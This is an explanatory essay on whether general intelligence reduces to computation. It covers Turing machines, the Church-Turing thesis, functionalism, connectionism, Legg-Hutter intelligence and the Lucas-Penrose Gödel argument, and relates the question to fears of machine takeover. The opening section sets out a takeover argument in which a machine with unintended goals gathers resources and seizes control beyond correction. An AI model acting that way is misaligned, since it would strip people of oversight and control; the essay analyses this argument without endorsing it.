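# Whether general intelligence reduces to computation, and what the answer means for machine takeover

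## The question and the ideas it needs

The computational theory of mind is the view that the mind is a computing system. Reasoning, planning and using language would then consist in transforming states step by step according to fixed rules, as a computer does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* stresses that supporters of the view, called computationalists, mean it literally and not as a comparison. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, calls it the main paradigm in cognitive science, but also describes a cluster of positions whose holders disagree about what computing is and how much of the mind it covers. If some version of the theory is right, a computer could perhaps have general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide, open-ended range of tasks and situations well, including new ones. Some people who expect such machines also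 fear a takeover, in which humans lose control over the future to AI systems that pursue goals people did not choose.

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject this whole line of thought. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, hold that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. The publisher's summary of the book's first edition, which appears in Mind Matters' *New Routledge Book on AI* (2023), draws the consequence for takeover outright: AI systems "able to 'will' a takeover of human society" are impossible too. For a foil, the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) uses Elon Musk, who said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years, on its way to becoming "an immortal dictator".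 Musk's date has passed. The worry does not depend on his date, though, and the argument behind it fits into three sentences:

People may build machines that plan, persuade, invent and write software better than any person can. A highly capable agent can have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), and almost any final goal is easier to reach if the agent gathers resources and keeps running (instrumental convergence). So a machine whose goal differs from what its makers intended could have both a reason and the means to take control from them, after which nobody could correct the mistake.

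Landgrebe and Smith dispute the opening sentence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they describe themselves as strict materialists and argue that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a system as complex as a human being. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), Rapaport replies that this argument shows at most a practical impossibility, given the mathematics in use today.

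### Three claims that come apart

People arguing about machine minds easily confuse three claims: that the mind is computation, that a computer could do what a mind does, and that a computer could pursue ends harmful to people. A person can accept one and reject another without contradiction, though each seems to lead to the next and people often defend or attack them together.

Someone can think that a computer could do what a mind does but that the mind is not computation. The best-known example for this position comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he gives answers that nobody outside could tell from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word. If the example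 works, a program can perform as a mind does without understanding anything.

The reverse combination, in which the mind is computation but no digital computer can match it, is odder, and whether anyone can hold it depends on what "computation" means. If the mind is ordinary digital computation, a computer with enough memory and time could in principle carry out the same computation. The only remaining doubt would be practical, since the brain's program might be too tangled for engineers ever to write it or train a machine to run it. The combination is possible if "computation" is defined more widely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* notes that a computationalist might even embrace "hypercomputation", meaning physical processes that compute what no ordinary computer can. If brains worked that way, a digital computer could not match the mind.

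A machine's ability is also a separate question from its danger. Someone might expect a machine to answer any medical, legal or engineering question as well as the best specialist, yet do nothing between questions. That person accepts that a computer could do what a mind does but denies that it would pursue ends of its own. A machine could also do harm without general intelligence. A program that pursues only the goal of breaking into computer networks could shut down a hospital, even if it couldn't do unrelated tasks such as planning a meal, though a program so narrow seems a poor candidate for takeover.

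### Turing machines and what they cannot do

The precise notion of computation on which the dispute turns comes from Alan Turing, who published it in 1936. A Turing machine is an idealised device with an endless tape of squares, each of them blank or holding one symbol from a finite stock. A head sits over one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of states. What happens next depends only on the current state and the symbol under the head. Each rule therefore has five parts, and a machine is nothing more than a finite table of such rules. Here is a complete table for a machine that adds one stroke to a row of strokes:

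| Current state | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | stroke | right | A |
| A | blank | stroke | right | halt |

If the tape holds three strokes and the head starts on the leftmost one in state A, the top rule applies three times, and each time the head passes over a stroke and leaves it unchanged. On the fourth square the head meets a blank, so the bottom rule applies, and the machine writes a stroke and halts. After four steps the tape holds four strokes, and the same two rules would turn nine hundred strokes into nine hundred and one. No step requires any idea of number. It is people who interpret the strokes as numbers and the machine as adding one.

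Mathematicians compress such a table into a transition function, δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q, where Q is the set of states, Σ the set of symbols, and L and R are moves to the left and right. The bottom rule becomes δ(A, blank) = (stroke, R, halt). Larger tables do more. One in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* adds any two whole numbers with only four working states: the machine rubs out the first stroke, fills the gap between the two rows, then goes back and rubs out one more. (The entry writes a number n as n + 1 strokes, so that zero is visible on the tape, and this is why two strokes have to go.)

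Turing machines are defined with unlimited tape and time so that no function counts as uncomputable merely because the machine ran out of either. Some computable functions therefore can't be computed in practice, since they would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. The definition also makes negative results very strong, because if a machine with unlimited tape and time cannot compute something, no computer that anyone builds will compute it either.

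Turing next treated the rule table as data. A table is a string of symbols, so a tape can hold it. He designed a single universal machine that can imitate any other machine M. The universal machine's tape holds M's table and a record of M's current state, tape and head position. The universal machine finds the rule that matches the record, writes a new record showing M one step later, and repeats. An ordinary computer does the same until its memory runs out, which is why loading a different program changes what it does.

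Some cognitive scientists thought this flexibility explained general intelligence, since a universal machine and a mind can both take on problems that nobody specified in advance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that computationalism does not need the analogy. The analogy is also loose, because the fact that a universal machine can run any program does not show that anybody has, or could find, the program for general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith focus their objection on this gap.

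Even the universal machine cannot solve some problems. If we change the bottom rule of the table above so that on a blank the machine leaves the square blank, moves right and stays in state A, it will run along the empty tape for ever. Anyone can see this at a glance with two rules, but nobody could with two million, so a general test would be useful. The halting problem is to work out, for any machine and starting tape, whether the machine will ever halt. No machine H can take the description of any machine, together with its starting tape, and always answer this correctly.

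Suppose H exists. Then an engineer could use it to build another machine, D, which takes the description of a machine and runs H to find out whether that machine halts when started on its own description. If H's answer is yes, D goes into an endless loop; if the answer is no, D halts. When started on its own description, D would therefore halt if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. (Turing's own proof in 1936 dealt with a closely related problem, telling which machines go on printing digits forever.) The result rules out a machine that gives the right answer for all programs, but not one that gives the right answer for a great many.

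### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

The halting problem is beyond Turing machines, but is it beyond every mechanical method? To say so requires a link between Turing's device and the looser idea of a method that anyone can follow by rote. Logicians call such a method "effective". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one:

- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
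- It produces the result in a finite number of steps, if nobody makes an error.
- A person could carry it out with only paper and pencil.
- It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The multiplication method children learn at school is an example. The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a person can work out by a method of this sort.

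Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because it ties an informal idea to a formal one, but the evidence for it is good. Church's definition used repeated substitution and Turing's used a tape with a moving head, yet both pick out exactly the same functions. Other definitions have since been shown to be equivalent. Nobody has produced a method that people would accept as mechanical but that a Turing machine cannot follow.

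The thesis concerns a person following a procedure, and this is what matters most for the dispute. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did sums for a living, and Turing arrived at his machine by considering such a worker's limits. The worker can take in only so many symbols at a glance, has a finite number of relevant states of mind, and can shift attention only a limited distance along the page at each step. From those limits Turing derived the tape, the states and the rule table. So the thesis applies to people working by rote, and the fourth condition on an effective method excludes insight by definition. When a woman recognises her brother's walk from the far end of a railway platform, she is not consulting written instructions. Perhaps a Turing machine could do the same, but the thesis does not settle this, and showing it would take a separate argument.

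People often skip the separate argument. The philosopher Pigliucci (2013) complains that defenders of strong computationalism invoke the Church-Turing thesis as if it were a mathematical proof that the mind computes, and he is right that it is not. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle would give their conclusion more support. It is the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal computing machine can simulate every finite physical system, including brains. But as Landgrebe and Smith point out, this is a conjecture about physics, and it goes well beyond anything Church or Turing claimed in 1936.

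### Simulation and the real thing

Even if a computer could simulate a whole brain, that would not settle whether it had a mind. A simulation reproduces the structure or behaviour of a process without necessarily instantiating it, which means being a real case of it. A meteorologist's computer can simulate a storm's pressure, wind and rainfall hour by hour, but no rain falls in the room. Searle makes the same point with a rainstorm and a fire, and asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

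The comparison with rain is a strong objection to inferring directly from "a computer can simulate it" that "a computer can have it". It does not settle the matter, because some simulations do what the original does. A laptop simulating a pocket calculator gives the sum of 17 and 25 as 42, just as the calculator would, and a simulated chess player wins real games. For some processes, then, having the right structure seems to be enough, and the disagreement is over whether thinking is one of them. Computationalists say it is, because minds and computers both process information and storms do not. Searle rejects even the comparison with arithmetic. He argues that a person who adds knows what the numerals mean, whereas the machine only turns some shapes into others, and an outside observer has to interpret the result as arithmetic.

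The takeover argument requires that a computer could do what a mind does, but it can leave open whether the computer would be thinking. Officials close harbours because of forecasts based on simulated storms, even though a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Likewise, answers from Searle's room would be as useful or persuasive as a native speaker's, because Searle stipulates that nobody outside can tell them apart.

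Goals are the harder case. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares a computer's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, and argues that machines will never have a will because nobody can model a will mathematically. Even if this is right, it protects people from takeover only if a simulated will cannot steer a machine's actions as a real will steers a person's.

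## The case that thinking is computation

The computational theory entered philosophy in the 1960s, in an argument about pain. Some philosophers held that pain is a kind of brain state. Behaviourists held that it is a disposition to behave in certain ways, such as wincing or crying out. Hilary Putnam (1975) rejected both views in *The nature of mental states*, an essay from 1967. He proposed that pain is a "functional state" of the whole organism, and he based his model of such a state on Turing's machines.

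### Putnam's machine table

Putnam models an organism as a probabilistic automaton. Like a Turing machine, it has a finite table of rules, but the rules give only probabilities for what happens next, and the machine has sense organs and muscles instead of a tape. For example, if an imaginary animal is in state 4 and its skin sensors register a burn, it might have a 90% chance of passing into state 7 and an 80% chance of pulling the limb away. Other rules would connect state 7 with nursing the limb, avoiding hot things and so on. If state 7 has all the connections that pain has, then an animal in state 7 is in pain, whatever its nerves are made of.

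Functionalism is the general view that what makes a state a pain is its role among inputs, outputs and other mental states. In Putnam's version, machine functionalism, that role is a place in a machine table. Functionalists can account for a soldier who is in pain but doesn't wince because he wants to look brave, a case that behaviourists find awkward. His behaviour comes from the pain and the wish together, and a functionalist can define pain partly by how it interacts with such wishes.

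Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, agreed that functionalism improved on its rivals, but they argued that mental states cannot be identified with the states in a machine table. If two people stub their toes and one is most likely to say "damn" and the other "darn", their tables differ, so by Putnam's standard they are in different kinds of pain. A bigger problem is that a table has a fixed, finite number of states, while a person can believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, and so on with no obvious end. People do stop somewhere, but Block and Fodor attribute this to limited memory and short lives. Beliefs also have parts, unlike the entries in a list of states. The belief that it is raining, for example, is somehow part of the belief that it is raining and cold.

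The two authors also pointed to a possible solution. The stroke-adding machine described earlier has only one working state, but its tape can hold any number of strokes, so the machine and tape together can be in an unlimited number of conditions. Perhaps thoughts correspond to combined conditions like these.

### Fodor's language of thought

Jerry Fodor developed this suggestion by treating thoughts as symbols on a Turing machine's tape rather than as states in its machine table. In his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, people think by computing over sentences in an inner code, often called Mentalese, which has basic symbols and rules for combining them. For example, to believe that John loves Mary is to stand in a certain relation to a Mentalese sentence built from the symbols JOHN, LOVES and MARY.

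The theory accounts for two facts about thought that machine functionalism left unexplained. Thought is productive, meaning that people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, just as they can form an unlimited number of sentences from a finite vocabulary. It is also systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. On this theory, both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in a different order, so anyone who can form one can form the other. If the thoughts were separate entries in a list, a person might well have one and lack the other.

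Fodor's theory also explains how a mere mechanism could reason. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, start from the sentence "John went to the store and Mary went to the store". It follows that Mary went to the store. A machine can draw this conclusion without knowing anything about shops, because it only has to detect the form "S1 and S2" and copy out one of the halves. Whenever the long sentence is true, the short one is true too. Logicians have found many such rules, in which operations on the shapes of symbols preserve truth, and Fodor and Pylyshyn took it as the founding hypothesis of classical cognitive science that the brain is a machine working in this way. (English isn't quite regular enough to be the inner code. From "John and Mary are friends" it does not follow that "John are friends".)

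The theory covers more than human thought. Western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when they hid it, and whether they have eaten it. They can use these records to work out which items have probably rotted or to plan a route between hiding places. The psychologists C. R. Gallistel and Adam King argue that a bird can combine its records in so many ways that it must have something like a computer's memory, which a processor can write to and read from.

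Neuroscientists objected that brains don't look like this. Colombo reports that neural activity does not seem to involve language-like symbols. Some researchers doubt that brains have a processor separate from their memory. Neurons are also far slower than silicon parts, so a brain doing one step at a time could not recognise a face or follow a sentence as fast as people do. A defender of Mentalese can answer the speed objection by allowing many processors to work at once, but researchers who wanted models closer to the brain looked for alternatives.

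### Neural networks

A neural network is a set of simple nodes, loosely modelled on neurons, joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each node has a number called its activation. If two nodes with activations of 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 0.8 and −0.4, the third receives (1 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −0.4) = 0.6, and a fixed function turns this total into the third node's activation. A learning algorithm sets the weights, so nobody has to write rules for the task. It repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Supporters of this approach, known as connectionists, had working models of speech perception and object recognition in the 1980s.

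Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that connectionists could no longer explain what the language of thought had explained. They considered a proposal that a network represents a thought as a set of active features, such as "John as agent", "loving" and "Mary as patient". This works for "John loves Mary", but "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would activate the same six features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Features such as "John as lover of Mary" would tell the two thoughts apart, but then the network would need about as many features as a language has sentences. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could run a symbol system, but argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only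 implement them.

Several connectionists replied that networks can be systematic without running a symbol system, and other critics thought Fodor and Pylyshyn had exaggerated how systematic thought is. Today's language models are neural networks, and they have no trouble with who loves whom. This shows that networks can do the task, but not how they do it, since training may have produced something like a symbol system inside them.

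The dispute between Fodor and the connectionists matters little to the question of machine intelligence. They disagree about which computation the mind performs, but both hold that it performs some computation. Engineers already run neural networks on ordinary digital computers, which are themselves networks of simple switches.

### The same mind in different materials

Putnam used the octopus, which he was sure feels pain, to argue against the view that mental states are brain states. If pain is a brain state, the same physical and chemical state has to occur in the brains of humans, lizards and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. The view requires the same of every other mental state, so it would fail if just one, such as hunger, had different physical bases in octopuses and mammals. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the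 possibility that one mental state can have many physical bases. Block and Fodor added other evidence for it. For example, after early brain damage, language can develop in the right half of the brain in people who would normally have it in the left.

The philosopher David Lewis thought the brain-state theorist could easily reply that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in octopuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* compares this to a lottery, where the winning number can be 61 one week and 03 the next without contradiction. Temperature also differs physically from case to case. In a gas it is the average energy of molecules flying about, and in a solid it has to do with molecules vibrating in place. Lewis's reply may save a modest version of the brain-state theory, but it doesn't make thinking machines any less likely, because it allows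 different materials to do the same job.

The weak point is the step from multiple realisability to computation. A mousetrap can use a spring, glue or a bucket of water, but catching mice is not computing. If minds are multiply realisable, a system isn't ruled out as a mind just because it is made of silicon, but it takes a further argument to show that what a human and an octopus share is a program. Putnam himself later turned against functionalism on related grounds, arguing that two systems can share a mental state without sharing a computational state, just as they can share it without sharing a physical one.

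There are also doubts about multiple realisability itself. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a function limits what can perform it, and that the brain's functions are much more demanding than philosophers assumed. Besides sending electrical pulses, neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the tissue, and to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Astrocytes, brain cells that are not neurons, help regulate the connections between neurons. Evolution has tangled the chemistry that keeps the brain alive with the way it handles information, so a different material that did everything the brain does might have to be very much like brain tissue.

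Cao's argument is a serious problem for anyone who expects silicon to have the same mental states as a person, but less of a problem for the claim that a computer could do what a mind does. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific abilities under restricted conditions, and notes that people don't care whether a chess move is spoken or shown on a screen. The takeover argument requires a wider range of abilities than Cao is optimistic about, but it does not require a machine to produce them the way the brain does.

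### Replacing neurons one at a time

In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing the cells of a person's brain, one by one, with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. After each replacement, the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so it does what it would have done anyway, and the person goes on talking normally. This is still true when no living cells are left in the brain. Anyone who believes that only living tissue can think has to say that the thinking stopped somewhere along the way, even though the person kept talking normally. David Chalmers later used a similar case to argue about conscious experience.

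If the chips match the cells, it is hard to see how the behaviour could change, but such chips may be physically impossible. Cao, who quotes Pylyshyn's example, points out that a neuron changes itself as it works, which alters how it responds to later inputs. A chip would have to reproduce this, along with the neuron's timing and chemical signalling. For some purposes the right unit to copy may be a single branch of a neuron, since a branch can release signals of its own.

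Pylyshyn's example also assumes that a neuron's responses are computable. If neurons did something that no Turing machine can do, no programmed chip could replace them. The example therefore cannot establish that the brain's work is computable, and computationalists often turn to physics to argue that it is.

### From physics to a simulated brain

The argument from physics is short:

1. A brain is a finite physical system.
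2. A universal computing machine can simulate every finite physical system.
3. So a universal computing machine can simulate a brain.

The second premise is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) defines "simulate" strictly. A machine perfectly simulates a system if some program makes the two indistinguishable in any experiment on their inputs and outputs. When both are prepared and measured in corresponding ways, the results must have the same probabilities. The machine must also work "by finite means", which requires, among other things, that only a finite part of it changes at each step and that a finite rule governs the change.

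A Turing machine fails this test if classical physics is true. A classical system can vary continuously, like the position of a rolling ball, and the ball has more possible positions than there are finite descriptions to write on a tape. A Turing machine can only approximate the ball's position, though as closely as anyone likes. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer and argued that it can simulate every real finite system under the known laws of physics. His quantum computer computes the same functions on whole numbers as a Turing machine, though it can do some tasks faster. An ordinary computer can work out the same probabilities by long calculation, so in principle a quantum computer isn't necessary.

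Deutsch presented his principle as a claim about nature, with the same status as the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute either one, but physicists would have to abandon the principle if a well-tested theory contradicted it. He saw no paradox in a physical device that computes what no Turing machine can, such as which programs halt, but nobody has found one. Anyone who thinks the brain is such a device should be able to say which part of its physics makes this possible.

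The two premises together imply that, given the laws that govern a brain and its complete starting state, there is a program that would turn the same inputs into the same outputs with the same probabilities. The argument does not provide a way to measure the starting state or find the program, and it does not establish how much computing the program would need. Cao mentions that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. The argument also does not show that the brain computes. By the same reasoning, a universal machine can simulate a stomach, and few people would conclude that digestion is computation.

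The argument from physics is still the most useful of these arguments for people who expect intelligent machines. It supports the claim that a computer could in principle do what a mind does, whether or not the mind is computation. A critic who accepts it has to look for a practical obstacle to building such a computer, as Landgrebe and Smith do.

### What successful models show

Successful research probably did more to persuade most cognitive scientists than arguments about octopuses and imaginary chips. This research includes neural networks that recognise objects and detailed models, many based on probability theory, of how people combine uncertain information. Cao says that for some narrow abilities, networks can now reproduce an animal's typical responses within a plausible margin of error.

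Computationalists need a model's steps to correspond to steps in the mind, as well as predicting behaviour. The evidence for this correspondence is stronger when a model takes longer on the problems that take people longer, and makes the mistakes that people make. It is stronger still when researchers can trace the steps in the brain, but this is the kind of evidence the theory has least of. Gallistel and King, both committed computationalists, admit that nobody has a well-confirmed account of how neurons carry out Turing-style computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says it is controversial how well deep neural networks, which have many layers of nodes, model the mind.

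Two recent books still draw on the success of these networks. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues that brains are literally computers and that intelligence is fundamentally prediction. A language model, which learns by predicting the next piece of a text, would then be intelligent in the same sense as an animal. In *The Emergent Mind* (2025), Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland explain thought in people and machines as the product of many simple neuron-like units acting on one another. McClelland was a leading connectionist in the 1980s, and the book extends that programme to language models. Both books make the computational view more plausible by showing how much simple parts can produce together, but they can't rule out that brains reach similar results in a different way.

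According to Colombo, researchers now combine ideas from the symbolic and network traditions with evidence from neuroscience. They still have to say what makes a physical system a computer, since on a loose definition even a wall or a bucket of water computes (Chalmers's account of implementation is one attempt to rule this out). In *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo and Piccinini (2023) defend the theory but list several things it has yet to account for, including consciousness and the fact that people think fast enough to act.

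### The Turing test

Turing wanted to avoid quarrels about what thinking is. In 1950 he suggested replacing the question "Could a computer think?", which he considered hopelessly vague, with a test. A judge exchanges messages with an unseen person or computer. A computer passes if the judge cannot tell that it is one.

Ned Block objected in 1981 that a machine could pass the Turing test without thinking. He imagined a machine that stores a list, prepared by its programmers, of every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. The machine never works anything out, so all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

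Nobody could build this machine. Suppose the judge has only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn and takes thirty turns. The list must then cover 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Cao argues from such physical limits that Block's machine is not a problem for functionalists, because nothing possible in our world could have the functional organisation it appears to have.

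Block's example shows that intelligent behaviour and intelligence are different things, because how a machine arrives at its answers also matters. But it is a weak practical objection, because no real machine could pass a long and searching test using only a complete list. It would have to produce at least some of its answers another way. A more ordinary problem with the test is that it covers only conversation, and only what one judge thinks to ask.

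### The Legg-Hutter measure

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a much broader yardstick in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses each action in the light of everything the agent has observed so far.
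- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it on a chosen universal Turing machine.
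- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ is the sum over all the environments in E, and Υ(π) is the agent's score.

An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, so success in the second counts for about a thousandth as much. The total score lies between 0 and 1. A program that can only play chess gets almost no reward in other environments, so its score is tiny however well it plays.

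The formula has no term for understanding or consciousness, which fits the claim that a computer could do what a mind does. One weakness of the formula as a measure is that its weights depend on the universal machine used to define program lengths, so a different choice of machine can change which of two agents scores higher. Another is that it assumes goals can be expressed as rewards.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because of the halting problem. A short program that has run for a million steps without producing anything may be about to match the agent's observations or may be stuck in a loop, and no general method can tell which.

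AIXI is uncomputable because it has to be perfect, so its uncomputability doesn't rule out a fully intelligent computer. An engineer can limit the search to programs below a certain length, stop each one after a certain number of steps, and get an agent that an ordinary computer can run. If each step offers only a finite number of possible actions, observations and rewards, a finite table can also list what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise in its first thousand steps, or its first billion. In principle, a computer can follow such a table, and a long enough one will earn a total reward as close to AIXI's as we like.

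Such a table would be as impossible to build as Block's list of conversations, and there is no general method for working out its entries. So the formula does not tell engineers how to make an intelligent machine. It also isn't evidence that they can't make one, because a machine can score far below AIXI and still outscore a human, unless people can do something no computable agent can.

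## The argument from Gödel's theorem

According to one long-running argument, people can recognise, for any given computable agent, a truth of arithmetic that the agent will never produce. The argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If the argument works, the mind is not a computation, and no computer could do everything a mind does.

### What Gödel proved

Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems. A formal system has a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving theorems from them, all exact enough for a machine to check any proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and a principle of induction. For every formal system there is a Turing machine that prints its theorems one by one, so a limit on formal systems is also a limit on machines.

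The first incompleteness theorem applies to any system S that meets three conditions:

- A mechanical procedure can list its axioms.
- It is strong enough to prove a modest amount of arithmetic.
- It is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its negation.

For every such system S, there is a true sentence of arithmetic, G, that S cannot prove. To find it, Gödel gave each formula and proof a code number, so that he could treat facts about proofs as facts about numbers. He then constructed G so that it is true if and only if S contains no proof of G. If S did prove G, some number would be the code of that proof. S could confirm this by calculation and so would also prove the negation of G, which a consistent system cannot do. So S contains no proof of G, and G is true.

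Even if S is consistent, it could still prove the negation of G. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2020) explains that Gödel needed a stronger condition, called ω-consistency, to rule this out. A system violates this condition if it proves that some number has a certain property while also proving, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it lacks the property. The logician J. B. Rosser later found a different sentence that a system can neither prove nor refute as long as it is consistent. The argument about minds only needs G to be true and unprovable in S, and consistency is enough to guarantee both.

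Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency. A stronger system can sometimes prove the weaker one's consistency. Second-order arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic, and so on without end.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem against mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine. His argument, from Lucas (1961), *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, goes roughly like this:

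1. Suppose someone proposes a machine M as a complete model of the human mind.
2. M has a definite number of basic operations and starting assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it produces as true are the theorems of some formal system S.
3. If S is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence G, which M cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
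5. The person can therefore do something M cannot, so M is not a complete model of the mind.
6. The same reasoning defeats any other machine, so the mind is not a machine.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a routine for adding infinitely many Gödel sentences has another one that the routine misses. Lucas saw the argument as a contest in which the mechanist has to name a machine and Lucas then finds the sentence that defeats it. He needed only one difference between the mind and the machine, and did not claim that minds are better in every way.

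Not everyone can follow Gödel's proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* mentions a critic, Coder, who objected that Lucas had at most shown that a few competent logicians are not machines. Lucas replied that it was merely more obvious in their case that they are not machines.

### Penrose's version with halting

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) looked back on his paper and asked why he had not used Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove and is directly about machines. He thought Gödel's theorem gave him something more. The physicist Roger Penrose did use Turing's. The proof that no machine solves the halting problem starts by assuming a machine that always gives the right answer. Penrose makes a weaker assumption, that mathematicians have a sound procedure, A, for detecting computations that never halt. A may fail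 to reach a verdict, but because it is sound, it never certifies that a computation runs forever when it actually halts.

Suppose we number all the programs that take one whole number as input, and write C<sub>q</sub>(n) for program q running on n. Procedure A takes q and n as inputs, and halts only if it has certified that C<sub>q</sub>(n) never halts. Otherwise, A runs for ever.

When A is given the same number twice, the computation A(n, n) depends only on n, so it must be one of the programs on the list, say program k. Then C<sub>k</sub>(n) is the same computation as A(n, n) for every n, including k, so C<sub>k</sub>(k) is the same computation as A(k, k).

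Suppose this computation, C<sub>k</sub>(k), halts. Then A has certified that C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts. *Since A is sound*, C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts, which contradicts the supposition. So C<sub>k</sub>(k) runs for ever. We have just worked this out, but A cannot certify it, because it could do so only by halting.

The argument depends on the words in italics. If A makes mistakes, A(k, k) may well halt, and then it is false that C<sub>k</sub>(k) runs forever. So the reasoning proves only that if A is sound, C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts. A machine can prove this too. Similarly, Stern points out in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that the system S can itself prove that if S is consistent, then G is true. People can establish more than the machine can only if they know that the machine is sound, or at least consistent.

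Penrose worded his conclusion to allow for this. He wrote that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm in order to ascertain mathematical truth". They may be using no algorithm at all, as he believes, but they may also be using an unsound one, or a sound one that they can't know to be sound.

Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) gives an example of how hard it is to tell which systems are consistent. The example adds the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the hypothesis is false, Peano arithmetic can find a counterexample and refute it, so the enlarged system is consistent only if the hypothesis is true. Anyone who could see whether this system is consistent would therefore have solved the problem. Lucas might answer that he means an idealised mind with unlimited time.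 But no Turing machine can sort all the consistent systems from the inconsistent ones, so crediting the idealised mind with this ability assumes from the start that it is not a machine.

### Fallible minds and unknown programs

Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas, before the 1961 paper appeared, that people might be inconsistent machines. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas's argument doesn't apply to it. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm anything. This is a fair point against a crude inconsistent machine. It is weaker against a machine that never uses its contradictions in reasoning, or one whose logic doesn't let everything follow from a contradiction.

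Mathematicians make mistakes that go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the error eleven years later. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable, and that only what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true should count as their output. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, complained that Penrose never makes clear what this means. Kempe's proof presumably felt unassailable to some who accepted it.

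Turing had already given a similar answer to the objection from mathematics. In a 1947 lecture he said that if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent, and that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible. A program can follow its rules perfectly and still print that 7 × 8 = 54. If a machine guesses, checks its guesses and withdraws some of them, its assertions need not be consistent, and if they are not, Lucas's third step does not apply. In 1950 Turing added that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines, and that a person who outdoes one machine has beaten only that machine, while another might be cleverer.

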